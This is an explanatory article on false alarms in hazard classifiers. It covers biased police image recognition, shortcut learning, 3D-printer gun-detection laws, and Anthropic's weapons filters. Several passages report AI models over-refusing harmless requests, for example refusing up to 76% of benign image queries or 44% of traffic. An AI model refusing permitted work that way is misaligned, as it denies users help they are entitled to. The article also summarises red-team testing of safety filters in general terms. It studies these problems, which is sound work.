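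Google's reply doesn't settle the question either, because a service can mislabel objects in hands of every colour and still do it more often for some, and Frey's statement gave no rates. BriefCam, whose video analysis several European police forces use, offered a weaker defence. It told AlgorithmWatch that its software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Maryland's inspector general reasoned similarly about the Kenwood alert. Kayser-Bril, in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, calls BriefCam's argument a common misconception. None of the vendors or cities AlgorithmWatch contacted had checked whether their systems gave the same results for all citizens.

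### Shortcut learning

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn surface cues from labelled photographs. If most of the photographs labelled "gun" show a hand around a grip, the network learns to use the hand and the grip as evidence of a gun. It can also learn to use the background or the colour of the skin.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a rule built on such cues a shortcut if it scores well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They demonstrate this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so a rule based on position fits the pictures as well as one based on shape. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance collapses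 when the shapes swap places, because it has learned to use position rather than shape.

The same thing happens with real photographs. A network that recognises cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

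Ordinary test scores don't reveal a shortcut, because developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, and the shortcut works equally well on both. Collecting more pictures doesn't reliably remove the shortcut either, because cows stand on grass most of the time and a bigger collection mostly contains more cows on grass.

Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in Google's training data, which would produce this kind of shortcut. This guess may well be right, but he writes in a later article that nobody can identify the causes without an independent audit.

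### Separating an object from its background

It is easier to measure how much a background influences a classifier than to find where that influence comes from. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of photographs in nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects, vehicles and musical instruments, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One set used backgrounds from other pictures in the same category, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. A second set used backgrounds from random categories. Both sets contain the same cut-and-paste flaws, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mismatch between object and background.

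Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds were randomised. Networks trained only on the nine categories lost 13 to 22 points. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still identified the missing object's category 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Averages understate how much a particular background can matter. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. A school camera films the same corridors every day, so a misleading background could cause the same false alarm repeatedly.

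More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less, and training on randomly mixed backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 17 points. That training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, because backgrounds carry real information that a network loses by ignoring them.

### Counterfactual image tests as an audit

The overlay test and the background experiment use the same method, often called a counterfactual test. An auditor holds the object fixed, changes one feature of the scene, and counts how often the label changes and in which direction. Outsiders can test a commercial product this way because they don't need access to the training data or the network's internals. The test also avoids comparing different people in different places, which makes ordinary error rates hard to interpret. Running each unedited picture more than once is a sensible precaution, because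 some models give different answers to identical inputs.

The result can depend heavily on what the auditor asks. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used 50 scenarios, each in four near-identical versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten scenarios were ambiguous about crime, such as a person at a window who could be a burglar or the householder. None of the four models tested showed a significant difference by race when asked directly to choose between a criminal and an innocent reading. But when asked to describe the pictures or write stories about them, one model invented a gun in images of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask, and another described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have missed the invented gun. With only ten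 scenarios, these findings are warnings about particular models and not estimates of a rate.

A counterfactual test can also help to locate the fault. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, applied one to the problem of warning construction workers who stand too close to an excavator. Each of 355 image pairs showed the same scene, machine and worker, with the worker inside the excavator's operating zone in one image and well clear of it in the other. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, classified each scene as safe or hazardous. They wrongly flagged 74% and 100%, respectively, of the scenes in which the worker stood clear.

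One might suppose that the models could not judge the distance. In fact, simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could usually tell near from far. The models also gave the nearer worker a higher hazard score in 79% and 73% of pairs. Zhou explains the false alarms by splitting the hazard score S into parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 if the worker is in the danger zone and 0 if not, b is the average score when the worker is clear, Δ is the average increase when the worker moves into the zone, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "hazard" when the score S is above zero. If b is well above zero, the model will flag most safe scenes, even if it detects distance well.

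Most of b appears to come from the worker and the excavator being in the same picture. Removing the worker cut Qwen's hazard rate to 11%, and the worker's presence affected the scores 2.4 times as much as distance in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. The pairing of worker and machine is a surface cue, so better visual perception would not have helped much. Making Qwen's answer depend on its internal estimate of distance cut its false-positive rate from 64% to 42% at equal recall, a better result than adjusting the threshold gave. At that rate, an alarm would still go off for so many safe scenes that it would be nearly useless on a building site.

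### Do current models still misread easy pictures?

Image-capable models have improved greatly since 2020, and many can now discuss a photograph instead of only giving it one-word labels, but familiarity could still mislead them in 2025. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on well-known animals, logos, flags and board games. The models were right every time about unaltered pictures. On altered versions, mostly in counting tasks, their accuracy averaged 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version instead.

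The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on easy questions, but they still make mistakes, mostly with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to get four related questions right on every repeated attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text.

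The 73% is a share of the models' errors, not of all the pictures. The test also exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary photographs, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already failed. Other tests have found similar problems, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Some of the remaining errors concern what a thing is for or what people are doing, which a hazard classifier often has to judge. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a light aircraft with its access panels open and several people around it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 took the people for visitors on all three attempts, although the open panels showed that they were crew preparing the aircraft. Elorian, an AI company, chose such examples to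 illustrate failures, so they don't show how common the failures are. Miscounting mugs is also a very different error from mistaking a thermometer for a gun. A current model might well pass AlgorithmWatch's original test, but a single pass would prove little, as did the original single failure.

Dedicated image safety filters vary widely in how often they agree with people. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with human judgements of 400 AI-generated images and found agreement on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The disagreements include both false alarms and misses, so we can't tell from even the highest figure how many harmless images that filter would block. *FVH-Bench* (2026) includes 200 harmless images, such as guides, notices and app screens, in the same visual forms as its harmful examples, which lets researchers count false alarms directly.

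### Refusals set off by pictures

A model that recognises a harmless picture may still refuse to help with it. This is over-refusal if the model's own policy would have allowed an answer. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured over-refusal with 300 harmless requests that included images. Some of the images exaggerated a risk, some requests opposed a harm, and others could be read as harmful, but only in an unlikely way. The leading models of the time refused up to 76% of the requests, and the safer models tended to refuse more. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) recorded GPT-4.1 and other models refusing a request to describe an image because they misinterpreted an instruction written in it.

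Over-refusal also affects image generators. *OVERT* (2025) tested five leading generators with 4,600 harmless prompts and found the problem widespread. It also included 1,785 unsafe prompts, because a generator that accepts everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

All of these refusals might have come from misreading something in the request or the picture. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the picture's content. They tested 17 downloadable models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. In each setting, they sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding text requests, each once alone and once with a plain white image.

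The white image made ten of the 22 settings stricter. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B was affected most, refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. The largest version of the same model rose only from 40.6% to 42.5%, and some other models refused fewer harmless requests with the image. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings, so the cause was usually the presence of an image, not its content. A developer who measured over-refusal with text alone would not find out that attaching an ordinary photograph could nearly double it.

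## Gun-part detection in 3D printers

In May 2026 New York became the first American state to pass a law requiring 3D printers to check every design for gun parts and refuse to print any they find. California followed in September. Neither requirement is in force yet, and each depends on a finding that the technology is feasible.

A detector that reads a printer's files gets the object's exact dimensions, while one that reads photographs can be misled by bad lighting or the background. But the dimensions don't show what the object is for, and many harmless parts have the same shape as some part of a gun.

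### From a design to a printed object

Most home printers build an object by pushing melted plastic through a moving nozzle, one thin layer at a time. A designer draws a 3D model and usually saves it as an STL file, which describes only the object's surface. A program called a slicer then cuts the model into horizontal layers, plans the nozzle's path and writes it out as G-code, a long text file of simple commands such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic. The printer's built-in software, its firmware, carries out these commands in order, without a description of the whole object. In an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the G-code for a plain rectangular part with a few holes ran to 173,490 lines.

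The slicer is the easiest place to put a detector, because the complete model is there and an ordinary computer can analyse it. But the check is binding only if the printer refuses jobs from any other slicer. EFF expects many manufacturers to choose this design and warns that it would limit owners to the manufacturer's own software.

A detector in the firmware would check every job, whichever slicer prepared it, but it would have to reconstruct the object from the G-code. EFF argues that the small computers inside many printers cannot do this, so the printer would have to send each file to an online service. That would cause delays and expose private designs. Some workshops already manage their printers through a cloud service, which could check files as users upload them. A detector could also use images from a camera inside the printer, but only after printing has started.

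Both states' laws define blocking technology as something that stops every print job unless a detector has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun. Taken literally, this definition would also require a printer to refuse a file that the detector cannot read, or one that arrives while the checking service is offline. Users would see these refusals as false alarms, even though no classifier had mistaken anything for a gun.

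### Parts that share a shape

Guns contain tubes, springs, pins and levers like those in other machines. A barrel is a tube, like a piece of plumbing. A spring housing may be a hollow cylinder with one closed end in either a gun or a door latch, and a hinge has a pivot much like a trigger's. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, describes an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles an auto sear, a part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. A hand drill's body has a grip, a trigger and roughly the outline of a pistol.

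A printed part's function depends on its material, the parts around it and how the person who prints it plans to use it, and a design file may contain none of this information. EFF points out that the proposed rules would also cover printers that use concrete or chocolate, although a gun-shaped object made from either is unlikely to do much harm.

Legal definitions often also refer to purpose. California's law covers parts "designed for use in converting" a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. An earlier draft also covered unfinished gun frames, which California law defines partly by how a seller markets them. A detector cannot measure purpose or marketing, so it has to use resemblance as evidence of them, which makes shape a surface cue even when it is measured perfectly.

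Toys and film props have the opposite problem, since their makers intend them to look like guns. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, calls automated detection effectively impossible and asks how a detector could tell a replica from a weapon or a tube from a barrel.

Some shapes are much more distinctive than others. A plain tube has a length and two diameters, and many harmless tubes share all three with some gun part. The frame of a particular pistol has many curves, holes and slots, and few other objects are likely to match them all. A detector could therefore recognize distinctive parts from a list of known designs quite accurately. It is much harder to tell whether an object could be part of any gun, and for a plain tube this is impossible from shape alone.

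### Two experiments from 2018

Two early experiments, by overlapping teams at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo, treated the problem as ordinary image recognition. For the first, described in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) took 30 models from Thingiverse, a design-sharing website. They rotated each model in steps of 15 degrees and projected its G-code onto flat planes, producing images similar to the object's shadow. They discarded by hand the images they judged unrecognisable, which left 61,340 images of 28 by 28 pixels, divided equally among ten classes.

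Four of the ten classes counted as guns: pistols, revolvers, "special revolvers" and gun parts. The other six were toy guns, gun-like objects, portal guns from a video game, horses, cups and a Father's Day gift. A small neural network reached 98.16% accuracy. One of the models in the pistol class was a "Beretta prop gun", so the network was trained to treat at least one prop as a weapon. That label is reasonable for testing shape recognition, but not for testing whether an object is dangerous.

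The paper reports 98.16% accuracy but no false-positive rate, though its figures allow a rough estimate of the possible range. An error rate of 1.84% on 9,500 test images is about 175 mistakes. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the whole collection, about 5,700 of its images were harmless. The false-positive rate would then be about 3.1% if all 175 mistakes were harmless objects labelled as guns, and zero if they were all missed guns or confusions between harmless objects, such as a horse labelled as a cup.

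In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) describe the second experiment, which tested two places for a detector. It used 22 models, including guns, toy guns and other gun-like objects, with much the same ten labels. In the first set-up, the detector read all the G-code before printing began. For this test the team made 62,200 images, which were larger than those in the other dataset. A network given one recognisable view of each object was right up to 92.1% of the time. One given three views at once, including those that people could not recognise, reached 93.6%.

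In the second set-up, cameras would photograph the object during printing. The team simulated this with a new image after every five layers, and the network updated its classification until its average confidence passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, one version stopped after about 19 images and was right only 14.6% of the time, little better than choosing randomly among ten classes. At 0.7, it stopped after about 71 images and was right 78.4% of the time. The sequences averaged about 100 images, so the printer would have finished roughly 70% of a typical object before the network reached its final classification.

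Both sets of results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because 22 or 30 models can represent only a tiny part of what people print. C3PO's test images were also chosen at random from the same collection as its training images, so the network could have seen the same pistol or cup from other angles during training. A fairer test would use models left out of training entirely and include many more harmless parts, especially the brackets, pipes and hinges that these datasets lack.

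### What a 2% false-positive rate would mean

Suppose a detector wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prints, 1 print in 10,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 99% of gun parts. All three figures are assumptions. The 2% was chosen because it is close to the 2018 error rate, which a reader might mistake for a false-positive rate. The true base rate of gun parts may be much lower than 1 in 10,000.

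Out of 1,000,000 prints, 100 are gun parts and 999,900 are harmless. The detector blocks 99 of the gun parts and 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000 harmless objects. Its precision is

99 ÷ (99 + 20,000) ≈ 0.5%

so about 200 of every 201 or so blocks are mistakes. This is the same effect of a low base rate that Bayes' rule describes for any hazard classifier.

Someone who prints 200 objects a year would have four wrongly blocked. That might be tolerable for ornaments, but it would be more serious for someone building a machine from 50 different printed parts. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector would block at least one part is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

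A detector that mistakes a bracket for a gun part will probably make the same mistake on every copy, so a small company that sells the bracket could not print any of its stock. The average false-positive rate would not show this, because most users would never notice a problem while a few could not print a product they sell.

### A newer detector with published error rates

Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* reports much better results for a narrower task: recognising 28 known designs for a small device that converts a Glock pistol into a machine gun. The detectors receive the complete 3D model, as they would in a slicer.

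The best detector, which uses no AI, calculates how an object's surface would naturally vibrate and compares the result with those of the known devices. In a test on 1,000 harmless models and about 4,000 versions of the devices, it raised no false alarms, missed two devices, and took about a tenth of a second per file. Two neural networks, one working from pictures of the object and the other from points on its surface, were nearly as accurate.

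Zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless models is impressive, but it doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The Columbia team wants a rate below 0.01% before anyone deploys such a detector. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless models with no false alarms, which fits the team's view that it needs datasets 10 to 100 times larger.

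The difference matters a great deal in practice. The table keeps the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the recall of 99%.

| False-positive rate | Harmless prints blocked per million | Blocks that are right | Wrong blocks for someone who prints 200 objects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 20,000 | 0.5% | 4 a year |
| 0.3% | about 3,000 | 3% | 1 every 20 months |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 1 every 50 years |

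At a rate of 0.01%, most hobbyists would never get a false alarm, but that rate might not hold for other parts. The Columbia team sees no reason why its methods would behave differently on them and regards wider coverage as mostly a matter of adding data. That seems optimistic for simple parts, since no amount of data would separate a plain barrel from a pipe of the same size. The conversion device is a specific object, and the harmless models it was tested against were everyday scanned objects and mechanical parts, not close lookalikes.

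Companies have published much less about their error rates. *Daring AM* describes two products, an algorithm that the printer-management service 3DPrinterOS is developing with Montclair State University and Print&Go's 3D GUN'T. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests that catching 90% of gun parts would probably be pretty good, but that the false-positive rate should not be "high or even above zero". Most classifiers can't achieve zero false positives, but avoiding them is the right priority for a tool whose users are nearly all harmless.

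### New York's law

New York put its requirement into a budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* gives the state 90 days from the law's effective date to convene a working group of experts in printing, AI, firearms, product safety and other fields. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for blocking technology, including the performance of the detection algorithms. State officials must issue regulations within nine months of receiving the recommendations. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, officials need not issue regulations until it decides otherwise.

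This section of the law sets no limit on false positives, though the working group could recommend one. It defines "illegal firearm parts" broadly, to include any "major component of a firearm", and having more parts to detect likely means more harmless lookalikes. The term "three-dimensional printer" also includes machines that cut a shape out of solid material, which many metal workshops use.

The state may also keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and give approved developers access to it. This should help make detectors more accurate, since developers can't easily test them without examples. The law doesn't provide for a similar library of harmless lookalikes, which would be just as useful for measuring false alarms and much safer to share.

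### California's June draft and the law it became

California's bill, AB 2047, changed a great deal in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) summarises the draft of 15 June 2026, which required the state's Department of Justice to write detailed performance standards by September 2028, including acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The draft did not allow the standards to require a false-negative rate of zero, so its drafters accepted that some gun parts would go undetected.

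Amendments in August removed all of this. The governor signed the final version on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The enacted text (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026) does not mention false positives or false negatives. Instead, it requires the department to check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry.

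| | June draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | The law itself | An ASTM standard that shows blocking is feasible |
| State guidance | By 1 September 2028 | Within 24 months of finding such a standard |
| Error rates | Standards must include acceptable rates | Not mentioned |
| Ban on selling printers without blocking | From 1 December 2029 | One year after the state's guidance |
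| Exemptions | Several industries, gun makers, government, prop studios and resale of older printers | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |
| Penalties in the text | Up to $25,000 per violation in civil cases; a crime to disable blocking in order to make guns | None specified |

If ASTM published a suitable standard in mid-2027 and the department took its full two years, the sales ban would begin in mid-2030. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look for one, and the ban may never begin.

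The state could still limit false positives. The department's guidance must set minimum performance standards, and the law allows the department to add requirements that ASTM leaves out. But the June draft would have required it to publish acceptable error rates, which anyone could have challenged or compared with test results. The enacted law lets it describe good performance in other terms, or rely on the detection rate alone, which would reward manufacturers for blocking too much.

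Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard, because gun parts and harmless parts often have identical shapes. He considers the law effectively dead. The Columbia results make his prediction less certain. ASTM could write a workable standard for matching files against a list of distinctive parts. That standard might not satisfy California, because the law's definition depends on whether a file "would produce a firearm", which a match against a list only partly establishes.

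### The case for blocking

The main supporter of both laws is Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that sponsored the California bill. It argues that existing laws punish people after they have made a gun, while a check in the printer could stop them from making it. Printed guns typically have no serial number, so police can't easily trace them, and the person who prints one does not have to pass a background check.

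Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) lists recent cases in California, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited an Everytown report of a 1,000% rise in police recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024. Columbia's page reports that police seizures in New York City rose from about 100 in 2019 to more than 600 in 2022.

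These figures show a problem that is growing but involves a very small share of printing. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the world has more than 3 million printers. Seizures undercount printed guns, but gun parts are probably still rare enough that a detector's false-positive rate will determine how most owners experience it.

Supporters' argument doesn't require a perfect detector. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes the policy as a bet that blocking a print will discourage most people who would otherwise try to make gun parts. That is plausible for a teenager with a downloaded file, but there is no experience with such a law to test it against.

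Everytown also told California's senators that the necessary technology already exists. Physna, an Ohio company that makes software for searching 3D shapes, calls geometric search mature and ready for this use. Columbia's tests support the claim for one kind of device, but not yet for every part that the laws could cover.

### What legitimate users would pay

David Tobin, who led much of the opposition in California and runs the Community Manufacturing Initiative, objects to the principle. In *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, he argues that making guns with a 3D printer is already illegal and that the state should enforce those laws instead of regulating everyone's printer. Supporters reply that police rarely know what someone is printing at home. The disagreement is partly about how much inconvenience to impose on millions of people to stop a few, and it can't be settled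 without an estimate of the false-positive rate.

Users would face other problems even if the detector never made a mistake. EFF expects manufacturers to pass on the cost of developing or licensing a detector and updating its list of designs. Owners tied to one slicer could lose features, or be unable to use their printer at all if the manufacturer went out of business. Businesses would have to trust an online checking service with unreleased designs. EFF also fears that other groups would later demand the same checks for copyright or obscenity, though neither state's law provides for that.

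The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) lists an unusually mixed group of opponents, including gun-rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, shared workshops such as Noisebridge, the repair company iFixit, and engineering and aerospace firms such as ESAero and Mantis Composites. Decker's association supported the legislation in both states, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement.

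Some of those firms opposed the June draft even though it exempted printers for aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies. The exemption covered only printers made for such companies and sold exclusively to them. Large companies with specialised machines would have avoided most of the problems caused by false alarms, but a small manufacturer that used the same printers as hobbyists would not have been exempt.

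The August amendments removed the industrial exemption. Fabbaloo noted that big printer manufacturers such as Stratasys had stayed out of the debate until then, presumably because they thought the bill did not affect them. The enacted law treats large and small manufacturers alike, but it extends the risk of false alarms to factories, where one blocked part could stop a production line. Everytown still described the final bill as a rule for "consumer" printers, although the text contains no such limit.

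The one remaining exemption covers printers used only to make props in the entertainment industry. It is a sensible way to handle objects that a detector is bound to misclassify as guns. Like the trusted access schemes that AI companies run for professionals, it depends on who is printing rather than on the object's shape. A hobbyist making a replica for a costume would not qualify, nor would a studio that also used its printer for other work.

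The exemption for existing printers that Morales (2026) reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* may protect owners less than the headlines suggest. Nothing in the law stops people from using the printers they have, but once the ban begins, it will cover any sale of a printer without blocking technology. The final text dropped the June draft's exception for private resale, so as written, the ban would apply to someone selling an old printer to a neighbour.

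The department can add further exceptions by regulation. It could also require a quick way to appeal, which the law does not provide. If a printer rejected a bracket, the user could then show a reviewer the machine the bracket belongs to, information that no detector can get from the file.

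## How Anthropic trains its weapons filters

Filters on AI models check words instead of shapes, but a harmless request can resemble a dangerous one, just as a machine part can resemble a gun part. Anthropic uses such filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are separate from Claude's own training to refuse harmful requests, so Claude may decline a harmless question, or a filter may block one that Claude would have answered.

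### A constitution with two lists

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. It starts with a classifier constitution, a written set of rules for what the filter should block and allow. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper.

The constitution published with the paper covers only chemical weapons. It lists broad harmful activities, such as acquiring or producing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. The list of things to allow is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as that of baking, batteries, soap and fireworks, and everyday requests with no chemistry, such as writing a film review. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, which a chemical weapons filter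 should leave to other safeguards.

Some of the everyday entries seem to be there because they share words with the harmful list. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture, developing "release systems" for a computer program and increasing concentration when working. A filter trained on such examples is less likely to treat the word "concentration" as a sign of danger.

### From rules to training examples

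A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples to learn from, so rules alone are not enough to train one. The team gets the examples from a language model that has not had the usual training to refuse. This model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team then translates and rephrases the examples to create more of them, so that the filter depends less on particular wording.

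Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests, which it bought from contractors instead of taking them from its users' conversations.

Synthetic examples remove the need to collect and label real conversations about weapons, and the team can produce new ones whenever the rules change. But the filter learns what harmless chemistry looks like from the categories someone thought to list. Most of the published categories cover household products, general descriptions of industry or school lessons. A few, such as chromatography and nanomaterials, are closer to what a working chemist might ask about.

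### What the harmless examples do to false alarms

A student might ask how to find the concentration of acetic acid in vinegar by titration, a standard school experiment in which the student adds a measured amount of a base until an indicator changes colour.

Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 harmful chemistry requests and 1,000 ordinary requests, only 10 of which mention chemistry. A filter that flags all chemistry makes 10 mistakes in 2,000 examples, or 0.5%. Training would do little to correct this, and the filter would block a student asking about titration. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless chemistry questions, the same rule makes 1,010 mistakes in 3,000 examples, or about 34%, so training pushes the filter towards features that distinguish titration from weapons production.

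These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues ran a real version of the comparison. They trained filters without the examples from the harmless list, keeping the pool of ordinary requests. Including the examples improved the filters' detection of harmful requests by over 40%. The examples help because the team sets its thresholds by a limit on false alarms. A filter that confuses titration with weapons production needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more dangerous requests through.

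Leaving out any one of the list's three parts also made the filters worse. In preliminary experiments, the team found topics that one version of a filter blocked too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later rewrite of this kind for biology.

Adding more harmless examples does not always help. The team discarded one automatically generated set because its supposedly benign requests were so close to the harmful categories that they blurred the boundary between the two. The team also got better results by building the filters from models that had not yet had safety training. It suspects that a model already trained to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, has trouble learning a narrower rule.

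### Choosing the thresholds

The 2025 system has an input filter that scores the user's request and an output filter that scores Claude's answer after each token (a word or part of a word) as Claude writes it. Each output score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as one score crosses the threshold. A long harmless answer, like a long session, therefore has more chances to set off a false alarm.

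The team tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall within these limits:

| Harmless test set | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| Conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations | 0.5 percentage points above the unfiltered model |
| Single requests from WildChat | 5% |
| OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful | 5 percentage points above the unfiltered model |

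This works like a budget. To apply Elkan's rule, Anthropic would have to say how many blocked chemistry students are as bad as one successful request for help with a weapon, and few people would want to name that number. With a budget, Anthropic doesn't have to name it, though the budget still implies one. None of the limits applies specifically to scientists.

### The test on real conversations

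The team then tested the chemical weapons filters on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With the filters on, the system also refused 95% of synthetic attacks, so the increase was not small simply because the filters rarely block anything.

Anthropic's announcement says the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but the error bars treat the refusal rates with and without filters as separate estimates, each with its own sampling error. The paper's description suggests that both systems processed the same 5,000 conversations. If so, the filters clearly caused some extra refusals, and the uncertainty is about how many they would cause in all traffic. Allowing for chance, 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations would fit a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

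Chemistry questions gave much higher figures:

| What the team tested | Harmless items that the filters blocked |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (rise in refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions | 26.05% |

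The filters thus blocked about one in four of the hardest questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were not good enough at advanced chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. But they compared the classifiers at a robustness of only 20%, which apparently means that each caught 20% of attacks. Using a larger classifier might help less when the filter is set to catch nearly all attacks. The shortage of advanced topics on the harmless list is another plausible cause, and Anthropic could fix that without a larger model.

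### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

An earlier prototype, which covered all four kinds of weapon, performed far worse, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team had deliberately favoured catching harmful requests over avoiding mistaken refusals, because it wanted to find out whether outside testers could defeat the system. That version refused too much to be sold. If 10 requests in a million were dangerous, fewer than one in 40,000 of its refusals would have been correct.

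An improved version for the same four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%, roughly 25 times less. The team had greatly expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds, increased the training data and varied the examples in more ways. The team reports these changes together, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better separation of harmless and harmful requests and how much came from moving the thresholds.

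The 0.38-point rise does not continue this series. It belongs to a filter for chemical weapons alone, which has fewer subjects to block.

Anthropic began using its weapons filters in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and warned that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the filters, and by half since May, but it gave no rates. If the starting rate was 0.38%, a tenfold cut would bring it to about 0.04%, close to the rate Anthropic published the following January.

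### Reading the question and the answer together

One of the two main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) was to replace the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it.

By themselves, steps for dissolving, heating, cooling and filtering a solid could belong to many procedures, but they aren't alarming as an answer to a student's question about purifying aspirin in a school laboratory. The team replaced separate filters with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, mainly to catch more harmful exchanges. The share of live traffic refused still fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%. The two systems protected different Claude models, so some of the difference may come from what people asked those models.

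The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the separate filters because it used a larger model to check the answers. The second change was meant to reduce the extra computing.

### Why two stages can be cheaper and more accurate

That change was the two-stage check described earlier, in which a classifier that uses little compute sends only suspicious requests to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

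Suppose a company receives a million harmless requests. Its strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request and would wrongly flag 0.1% of them. Its weaker classifier uses 0.01 units per request and wrongly flags 5%, including half of the requests that the strong one would wrongly flag.

| | Cost | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Strong classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
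| Cheap, then strong | 60,000 | 500 |

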